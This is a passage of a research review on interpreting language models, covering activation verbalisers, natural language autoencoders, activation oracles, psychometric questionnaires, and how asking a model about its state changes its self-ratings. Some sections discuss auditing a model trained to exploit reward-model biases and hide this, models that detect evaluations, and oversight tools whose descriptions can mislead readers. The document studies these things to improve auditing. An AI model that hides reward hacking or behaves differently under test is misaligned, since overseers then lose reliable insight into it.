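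Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these results show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. One rewrite, for example, turned a chemistry question with options A to D into a chatty message from someone in a laboratory, with no lettered options. A state that tracked exam format would also have weakened, and Devbunova's first probe responded to this kind of change.

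The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the model.

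### Could the verbaliser have answered without the activation?

Researchers can read the prompt themselves, so a verbaliser is useful mainly if it conveys *privileged* information, which is in the target's activations but not available from its input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first posted September 2025) tested whether verbalisers do this, starting with an established benchmark of simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. A trained verbaliser, an earlier relative of Activation Oracles, answered 64% of the questions from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary Llama model, given only the text, also answered 64%. For a Ministral model, the scores were 68% from the text alone and 61% from the activations.

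Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstructed text. It again averaged 64%. A verbaliser could therefore succeed on this benchmark by recovering the prompt and answering from its own general knowledge. Success would show that the activations preserve the prompt, but it wouldn't show what the target knows.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues wrote biographies of fictional people, which only the verbaliser learned. Suppose one biography gives Alice an invented favourite food. The target processes a prompt containing Alice's name, and a researcher passes its activations to the verbaliser and asks what she likes to eat. The target has never encountered Alice or the food, so a faithful verbaliser could not name that food. In the experiment, the trained verbaliser gave the answer from the biographies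 45% of the time when asked about favourite foods.

The table shows the verbaliser's accuracy on six attributes, including country, food and sport, for different combinations of knowledge.

| What the target learned | What the verbaliser learned | Accuracy across attributes |
|---|---|---|
| People whose traits fit their names | Nothing about them | 1–72% |
| The same people with the traits shuffled | Nothing about them | 0–8% |
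| Invented people with invented traits | Nothing about them | 0% |
| Invented people with invented traits | The same kind of biographies | 15–33% |
| Nothing about them | Invented people with invented traits | 12–45% |

The 72% figure is for country of origin, which a name often suggests. When the traits no longer fitted the names, the verbaliser's answers matched the original traits better than the ones the target had learned. With invented traits, the verbaliser's average accuracy was 24% when both models had learned the biographies and 27% when only the verbaliser had. These are separate tests, so the three-point gap means little, but nothing suggests that the target's knowledge helped. Guessing probably explains part of both figures, because the larger set of biographies used at most ten values for each attribute. But even a guess draws on the verbaliser's knowledge, because a target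 that has never read the biographies does not know the invented values.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their broader training. Their oracles had learned nothing about the people, yet accuracy on three open-weight models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some privileged information but missed most of it, since the open-weight targets answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly.

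Shared knowledge complicates real audits as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An AI auditor with an NLA could find this motive without access to the training data. But the NLA started as a copy of the same model, so it had inherited knowledge of those biases. Its descriptions could show that the weights contained this knowledge without showing that the target model was using it at that moment. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the descriptions did depend on the activations.

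### A concept in the activation but missing from the answer

A verbaliser can also leave out information that is present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether training an oracle on a particular model's activations makes it better at reading that model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), and then trained an oracle on each version's activations, using the same training questions for every oracle.

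For the Qwen versions trained only to give helpful hints in Taboo, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a version with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a version with the same secret. The loss was specific to the word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" version gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

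The concept was still present in the oracle. A linear probe on a late layer could identify which of the five words was the secret, with accuracy well above the 20% expected by chance. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the oracle's extra training in one group of layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most, so the training seems to have changed how the oracle turns the concept into an answer. The oracle probably learned to treat the secret as background because the secret was present in every training activation and never helped to answer a question.

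This is a problem for auditors, who would naturally train an oracle on the model they want to examine. If that model already has a hidden trait, the oracle may learn to ignore it. The evidence comes from only one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, and the differences were smaller for versions trained to refuse to reveal the secret. The Haiku 3.5 audit shows that a verbaliser built from the model under examination can report a hidden trait. Still, an oracle's failure to mention a trait is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

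### What a good reconstruction guarantees

An NLA's training does penalise omissions, at least if they make the activation harder to rebuild. But it does not require the description to be true in the sense a reader would understand. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "rewarded" and "punished" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor swaps them back before estimating the activation. The estimates do not change, so neither does the score, but a human reader now gets the opposite message. In symbols, if σ is the relabelling, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, then

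(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

A high reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA that began with implausible descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an ordinary NLA. Only 0.7% of its claims were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's.

The proof does not show that NLAs develop private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï therefore measured what readers could learn from two publicly released NLAs, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote short true descriptions and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. An AI judge read only the NLA's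 text and tried to pick the true description. The score is the share of false versions ranked below the true one, with ties counted as half.

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right NLA text, but it scored 0.563 even with the text for a different conversation, because the wording of the candidates gave some clues. The right text therefore closed only (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or 12%, of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma it closed 26%, while a judge reading the conversation itself closed nearly all of it. The same Qwen descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an account belonged to, scoring 0.857. This fits the earlier finding that NLAs convey themes better than details.

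An auditor can check claims about a conversation by reading it, so Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing. Comparing Qwen's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, showed whether the hint had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activation, but the information did not reach the NLA's description. Once the test prevented judges from succeeding by knowing the right answers, no judge reading the description closed more than 8% of the gap.

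Changing the training signal may help. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that descriptions can fit different sets of activations and still earn the same reward. Suppose activations have one dimension, and one description fits the values −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise. The best single guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1. Lek and colleagues instead trained the verbaliser on how well its text predicts the whole range of possible activations. This slowed the growth of false claims in three model families and kept the descriptions just as useful.

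### How the question limits the answer

With an oracle, the result also depends on what the researcher asks. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested several questions on the same activations, taken from text in which the target had already stated its recommendation, so the answer should have been easy to find. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" A question that listed the possible answers recovered the known answer by the study's own standard. A researcher who tried only the first wording might have concluded that the activations held no decision.

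Listing the answers makes the oracle more accurate in general. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence and found that scoring each candidate answer directly worked best. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. But a list can contain only possibilities the researcher thought of, and its order may affect the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the two results.

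A specific question also gives the oracle something to guess from. If a researcher asks whether the target represents the user as Russian, "yes" may be just a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to NLA descriptions because nobody had suggested Russian to the verbaliser. But an NLA may never mention the property a researcher cares about.

### Testing whether a description depends on the activation

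A simple check is to ask the same question about an activation from an unrelated conversation, as Denamganaï did. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question or from the verbaliser's general knowledge. A changed answer shows that the activation matters, but the verbaliser may only be recovering the text that produced the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to this *text inversion*. Researchers can test whether the activation adds anything beyond the text by comparing the verbaliser with a model that sees only the text, as Li and colleagues did.

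Researchers can also design tests that cannot be solved from the text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) splits a model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part using activations from the first, choosing questions that are hard to answer from the first part's words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to play Taboo. This should remove much of what the two models share and leave what the training changed. The autoencoder's descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

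Li and colleagues suggest ruling out the verbaliser's own knowledge by choosing inputs to which the target and the verbaliser would give different answers. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the activations, it is probably reading them. If the verbaliser does not report a property, researchers need to ask it the same question about a model known to have that property. If it misses the property there too, its failure to report the property in other models is weak evidence that they lack it.

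None of these checks shows that the target uses the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the NLA's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers and the model usually gave one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link, but argue that the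 added direction may act like a new instruction to the model. The edit could then change the answer even if the original description misstated what the activation represented.

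## Do questionnaires measure the model or the questionnaire?

Researchers often collect self-reports by giving a model a questionnaire, usually one that psychologists wrote for people. The most popular questionnaires measure the *Big Five* personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Others measure wellbeing or willingness to take risks, and *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) adds scales for symptoms of anxiety and depression.

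Developers want to know how a model will come across to users, safety researchers want to know whether it tends to make risky choices, and some social scientists use models as stand-ins for human participants. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that rankings on performance tests can't be used to answer such questions. A psychological profile might show, for example, that one model is more accurate than another but easier to mislead. Such a profile implies that the model has a tendency beyond the specific answers it gave, one that would also appear with different questions and presumably in what the model does.

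### Why half the statements should point the other way

In a typical questionnaire, the respondent rates statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, so it is a *forward-keyed* item. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers the score, so it is *reverse-keyed*, and the researcher subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. Reverse-keyed items guard against *response bias*, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the item's content.

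Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer *x* with this model:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is the response bias and ε is random noise. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Because *k* multiplies only the trait, reversing an item reverses the effect of the trait but not that of the bias.

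Suppose a model is exactly average in neuroticism but leans toward high numbers, with m = 3, θ = 3 and b = 1. Ignoring noise, its answers are:

- forward-keyed: 3 + (3 − 3) + 1 = 4
- reverse-keyed: 3 − (3 − 3) + 1 = 4

This model gets a high neuroticism score of 4 on a scale with only forward-keyed items and a low score of 6 − 4 = 2 on one with only reverse-keyed items. A balanced scale averages the two and gives 3, the correct value. A model with a trait level of 4 and no bias would also score 4 on the forward-keyed scale, but it would answer the reverse-keyed items with 2, so its balanced score would be 4, which distinguishes it from the biased model.

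The same logic shows why a whole group of respondents differ from one another. If three people have trait levels of 2, 3 and 4 and no bias, their forward and reverse answers are (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2). The two kinds of answer move in opposite directions, so their correlation is −1. If three people all have a trait level of 3 but biases of −1, 0 and 1, their answers are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the correlation is +1. In general, if trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the average forward answer F and the average reverse answer R is

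Cov(F, R) = σ²b − σ²θ

where σ²b is the variance of the bias across respondents and σ²θ is the variance of the trait. A positive correlation means that the respondents differ more in bias than in the trait.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with public weights and ten proprietary models such as Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model counted as one respondent and received each item in a new conversation. The researchers compared the models with 20,993 people from an archive who had taken the same questionnaire. The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse answers.

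| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who say that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool, but models that give a high number to the first statement tend to give a high number to the second too. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items, but the correlations stay positive when these are excluded. Because language models often mishandle negation, Meyer and colleagues also repeated the analysis without reverse-keyed items that contain "not" or a similar word. The correlations changed by at most 0.08.

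Ignoring noise, F and R both have a variance of σ²θ + σ²b, so the correlation ρ is (σ²b − σ²θ)/(σ²b + σ²θ). Rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

σ²b / (σ²θ + σ²b) = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, response bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models (1.68/2) and 9% of the variation between people (0.18/2). Across the five traits, it accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people.

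These percentages describe the differences between models, not the makeup of any one model's answers. As with the Qwen models' evaluation-awareness scores, a trait that every model had to the same degree would not show up in them. But the estimated trait levels cluster near the midpoint of the scale, so there is little sign that all the models share a strong trait.

### Why a one-sided scale looks reliable

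Psychologists often judge a scale by whether its items agree with one another. The usual summary is Cronbach's α, which depends on the number of items *n* and the average correlation *r* between pairs of items:

α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.61, α is 6.1/6.49, or 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But response bias also makes answers correlate, so a high α doesn't show that the items measure a trait.

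Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, each a scale or task for a single trait. Five came from the Big Five questionnaire, and 24 came from a study of risk-taking in 1,507 people. Among the models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower average correlation between items (r = −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was 0.61 and α was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, agreement between items fell to about zero. After rescoring, a lean toward high numbers raises scores on the forward items and lowers scores on the reverse-keyed ones, so the two halves move in opposite directions. In people, the relationship was much weaker (r = −0.41), and balanced instruments still had good internal agreement.

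Some of the instruments used choices instead of self-descriptions. In one, the respondent chooses between a safe lottery and a risky one, labelled A and B. If the risky option is always B, a model that prefers the letter B appears to favor risk. The collapse on balanced instruments was just as clear for these tasks, so replacing questions with choices does not solve the problem.

It also persisted in ten versions of the procedure, including one that reversed the answer scale for every item. That change cannot separate trait from bias, because the bias still shifts all the items in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which would be much easier than writing new ones, but they have not tested this.

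The cause of the bias is unclear. If models had simply learned to agree with people, they should all lean toward agreement, but some lean toward disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split, with some models strongly preferring "yes" and others "no".

### Do more capable models have real profiles?

Response bias is weaker in some of the best models. Among the open models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly as models grew, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models showed less bias, with a median that matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions. When Meyer and colleagues scored the forward and reverse items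 separately, even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles on the two sets.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), after giving 18 models two Big Five questionnaires. For the largest instruction-trained models, scores on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of about 0.90, compared with about zero for Llama 2 models without instruction training. The scores also correlated with answers to other questionnaires as they do in people. For instance, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression.

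This result only seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues, because the two studies measured different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model 1,250 versions of the prompt, combining 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. The model had to answer as the person described, who might keep an aquarium or work in an animal shelter. The correlations therefore compare 1,250 sets of answers that one model gave in character. If the model added 1 to every answer, all the scores would shift equally and the correlations would not change. So a model can play characters consistently and still have a large response bias when it answers as itself.

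Agreement with other questionnaires is also weaker evidence than it would be for a person, because a model that has learned from human writing how agreeable people describe themselves can produce the right pattern across several questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves describe models as emulating human traits. On that reading, their result is good evidence of a skill at emulating traits that improves with model size and instruction training, but not of a personality that the model has by default.

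Models do differ in ways that response bias cannot explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral each word is. They split each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model's bias + model's own view of that word + noise

The fourth part is what remains after removing what the models agree on and each model's general lean. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for ratings of how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for ratings of whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations. This is convincing evidence of stable differences between models. However, the models were rating words, not themselves, and Kriegmair and Wulff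 leave open whether the differences predict behaviour.

### Rewording and reordering the questions

Balancing a questionnaire removes only a constant lean. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave four models a 42-item wellbeing scale with 21 reverse-keyed items, adapted so that the statements made sense for an AI. They asked about each item in a separate conversation, repeated the scale 20 times, and then made changes to the prompt that should not affect anyone's wellbeing. The average totals, on a scale from 42 to 294, were:

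| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Put the answer in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End each sentence with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | 199 | 175 | mostly refused | 183 |
| First rate a dialogue between two other people | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
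| Assume a dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

For Opus 4, asking for a code block raised reported wellbeing by 26 points, more than five times the standard deviation between repeated runs. A simple preference for high or low numbers can't explain this, because it would cancel out across the two halves of the scale. Within almost every condition, however, the model answered related items consistently, with no memory of its other answers. Tagliabue and Dung compare this pattern to a radio that jumps between stations when someone nudges the dial. A researcher who used only one version of the prompt would have found the scale reliable.

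Hedging might explain some of the shifts. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to everything would score 168, and three of the four models scored close to that with the unchanged prompt. Perhaps an extra task weakens a model's trained habit of answering questions about itself neutrally. Tagliabue and Dung did not test this, but they warn that models trained to express uncertainty may give artificially neutral answers. They also had to exclude many commercial models because they refused up to 80–100% of the time, so the results describe only models willing to answer.

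When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence later ones. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried three orders for a 120-item Big Five questionnaire: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo barely changed with the order, as is usual for people, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the questions were grouped by trait.

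Another of their tests suggests why. The models normally chose the neutral option for only two or three of the 120 items. Sandhan and colleagues then edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have chosen it for every previous item. After this change, the two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini and Llama chose it for all 120. These are old models, and newer ones may be less susceptible to this.

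Keeping earlier answers in the conversation can also make a model look more consistent. Sandhan and colleagues presented the answer options in three different orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three for 45% of items when they were asked separately, and for 91% when they were asked in one conversation. They attribute the difference to the model learning from its own earlier answers. This kind of consistency is not evidence of a more stable trait. The answer format matters too. *FATE-5* (2026) cites work in which rating statements and choosing between them gave substantially different personality estimates.

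### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A profile could still be useful despite some of these problems if it predicted the model's behavior. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), 12 instruction-trained models answered questionnaires and then did psychology tasks. One was a card game that rewards risk up to a point, and another tested whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. The largest Qwen model was the exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

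Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to users about as often as before. Instruction training made the models' self-descriptions much more stable, with 40% less variability for the Big Five traits, but it did not make them a good guide to behaviour.

One objection is that the Big Five are the wrong test, since even in people, Big Five scores rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this objection by using scenarios based on the questionnaire statements. Across 25 models and four traits, the models that rated themselves highest on a trait often did not show it most strongly in their behaviour.

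Tagliabue and Dung had more success measuring preferences than wellbeing. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to discuss, then let them explore four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Sonnet 4 took 55% of its letters from the favourite room and Opus 4 took 42%, but Sonnet 3.7 took 26%, almost exactly what random choice would give. When entering the criticism room earned ten times as many coins as entering the favourite room, the favourite room's share fell to 25% for Sonnet 4 and 33% for Opus 4. It's hard to tell from this how strong their preferences were, because nobody had told the models what the coins were for.

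Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether more specific questions would help. Instead of asking whether a model is cautious in general, they asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game. They gave 11 models both kinds of question and four tasks, and varied whether the questions and the task were in the same conversation. When they were, the specific questions predicted behaviour on three of the tasks about as well as intentions do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The Big Five questions had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07. Separating the questions from the task had very different effects on the specific questions:

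| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The best evidence for self-reports comes from honesty, where most of the correlation remained when the model could no longer see its answers. The result for stereotypes was also stable, but the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations.

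For giving in to users, the models' self-reports correlated fairly well between the two settings (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). When Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about two opposite policies, the models tended to adopt whichever policy the questions described. The questionnaire seemed to predict the behaviour because it had helped to cause it. The researchers therefore recommend asking the questions and observing the behaviour in separate conversations when trying to predict how a model will act in use.

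## Does measuring a model change its state or its report?

Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire can push a model toward the behaviour it asks about. Psychologists call this effect, in which measuring something changes it, *measurement reactivity*. Kassam and Mendes (2013), cited by Martorell and Bianchi in *Don't Ask*, found that reporting an emotion also changed people's emotional response.

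Reactivity is hard to study in people because nobody can be both asked and not asked at the same moment, so psychologists have to compare different people or different occasions. With a language model, a researcher can replay a conversation up to any point and then add a question or leave it out. Martorell and Bianchi used this to test whether a model's rating of its state describes the state it was in before anyone asked.

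### A rating question at every turn

They studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. The topics were the same for every model and mixed everyday tasks with situations likely to produce a particular mood. After every reply, they asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They kept these questions and the answers out of the continuing conversation, so no rating could influence a later one.

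They had a probe for each of the four concepts and read its score at three main positions:

- Before the question, averaged over all the tokens of the reply the model had just written.
- After the question, at the single token where the answer starts. The model computes its rating at this token.
- At the next ordinary turn, at the token where the model's next reply starts in the original conversation, which contains no rating question.

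The reading at the next ordinary turn isolates the effect of the question. The reading before the question is an average over a whole reply, while the reading after it comes from a single token at the start of a message, so the two might differ even if nobody had asked anything. The reading at the next ordinary turn comes from the same kind of token as the one after the question, and only the user's latest message differs between the two conversations. That message must therefore cause any difference between the two scores.

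### The rating follows the later reading

Over the ten turns, the average rating rose for all four concepts, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. Probe scores taken before the question rose for impulsivity but fell for wellbeing, interest and focus. Whether the models seem to have become more or less happy during the conversations therefore depends on which measure is used.

Ratings and probe scores could drift apart over time and still agree about which conversations are happier. Martorell and Bianchi therefore estimated the link between them after allowing for drift. In simplified form, their model is

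rating = model's baseline + drift over turns + β × probe score + effects of conversation and topic + noise

They report β in standard deviations, so a β of 0.33 means the rating is a third of a standard deviation higher when the probe score is one standard deviation higher. They also asked a control question, in the same 0-to-9 format, about how long the previous reply was. The table shows the average β over the eight models for the model's rating of its own state, with the probe read at different positions.

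| Concept | Before the question | Next ordinary turn | After the length question | After the rating question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Before the question, 13 of the 32 combinations of model and concept had a significant positive link between the probe and the rating, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the rating. After the question, 19 combinations had such a link, and the average was 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they include only the combinations with a significant link. Over all 32, the probe explained 1.0% before the question, 8.4% after it and 0.5% at the next ordinary turn. The probe still explained more after the question than before it, but most of the variation in the ratings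 remained unexplained.

Part of the problem might be that the question asks how the model feels now, while the earlier reading covers the reply it has just finished. Asking instead how it felt while writing that reply made little difference. The link with the earlier reading rose from 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.08 for three of the concepts and hardly changed for wellbeing.

### How far the question moves the state

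Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect of the question on the probe score as

displacement = (mean after the question − mean at the next ordinary turn) / standard deviation at the next ordinary turn

The median size was 3.1, so a typical score after the question would be an extreme outlier among ordinary turns. The question about length, which mentions no feelings, had the same median effect. Across six questions, including one about the reply's formality and one about the user's mood, the medians ranged from 2.8 to 3.1, and each concept's average shift was in the same direction for all six.

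The change in the wellbeing score is therefore not caused by asking about happiness. All six questions interrupted the conversation and required a single-digit answer, and either the interruption or the answer format could be the cause. The experiment can't separate the two because it didn't include a question open to a prose answer.

A uniform shift in the scores would do little harm. If the question lowered three conversations' wellbeing scores from 1, 2 and 3 to −2, −1 and 0, a rating based on the new scores would still show which conversation had the highest wellbeing. But the question also scrambled the order, which is more serious. Scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, while the correlation between the score after the rating question and the score at the next ordinary turn was only 0.12. The length question gave a similar figure of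 0.15.

The conversation still had some influence on the state after the question. The correlation between the rating and the later reading rose from 0.14 on the first turn to 0.30 on turns 7 to 10. If the question had completely replaced the state, the length of the conversation should not have affected this correlation.

### Where steering has its effect

Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along each probed direction to test whether the models use these directions when they produce a rating. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 cases and the opposite way in two. The average difference in rating between steering up and steering down was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for the other concepts.

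Steering in a random direction can also change a rating. In the 1B and 3B Llama models, the researchers compared each probe with 20 random directions of the same length, and the probe had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases. In the 1B model, the probe for interest changed the rating by 0.70 points, while one of the random directions changed it by 3.83.

A further test on the 3B model steered only part of the conversation. The table gives the change in the rating, in points:

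| Concept | Whole conversation | Only before the question | From the question onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question moved the probe score on the last reply by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation, but the rating barely changed for three of the concepts. The answer token can attend to earlier activations, so the information was available, but the model hardly used it.

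This is the strongest evidence in the study that a rating is not a report of the earlier state, although it comes from one small model and the test kept the words of the conversation fixed. In ordinary use, a change in the model's state would probably change what it writes, and the model could then base its rating on its own words. Such a rating could be accurate, but a person reading the transcript could make the same inference.

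### Whose state, and which one?

A wellbeing rating should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the focus or impulsivity probe. But the matching probe was the best predictor in only 9 of the 32 cases, compared with about 8 if the probes were shuffled at random. A finer comparison did show a slight preference for the matching probe, though some mismatches were striking. In Llama 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

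The similarity of the probes' directions explained only about 3% of the variation in these mismatched links, so the cause is not that the probes are near-copies of one another. The ratings for different concepts had an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.02 for the probe scores after the question. A general tendency to give high or low numbers, like the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in questionnaires, would produce this pattern, and so would a general impression of how well the conversation is going.

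The ratings were not very specific to the model either. When Martorell and Bianchi asked how happy the user seemed, the answer moved with the model's rating of its own happiness (0.27 standard deviations per standard deviation), as it did when they asked how happy "the assistant" seemed (0.39). For focus, the self-rating was more strongly linked to the rating of the user (0.38) than to the rating of the assistant (0.31). If the self-ratings drew on information about the model itself, one would expect a clearer difference between the results for the user and the assistant.

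### What the later reading may contain

The stronger link between the probe and the rating after the question may be less informative than it looks. The model computes the digit at the same token where the researchers read the probe, so the activation may already contain the answer. If preparing to write "8" happens to push the activation along the wellbeing direction, the probe would agree with the rating because it had detected the rating itself.

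The control question does not rule out the possibility that the probe partly detects the number the model is about to output. The probe score after the length question predicted the wellbeing rating poorly, but at that token the model was about to output a different number. Steering does not rule it out either, because pushing the model along a direction that partly encodes high numbers would also raise its rating.

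The probes may also miss the state that the ratings describe. For example, the instruction to act happy specified "friendly, encouraging phrasing", so a probe built from the resulting replies could detect a cheerful writing style instead of the state the model is rating. The weak link before the question shows that the probes and ratings disagree, but doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

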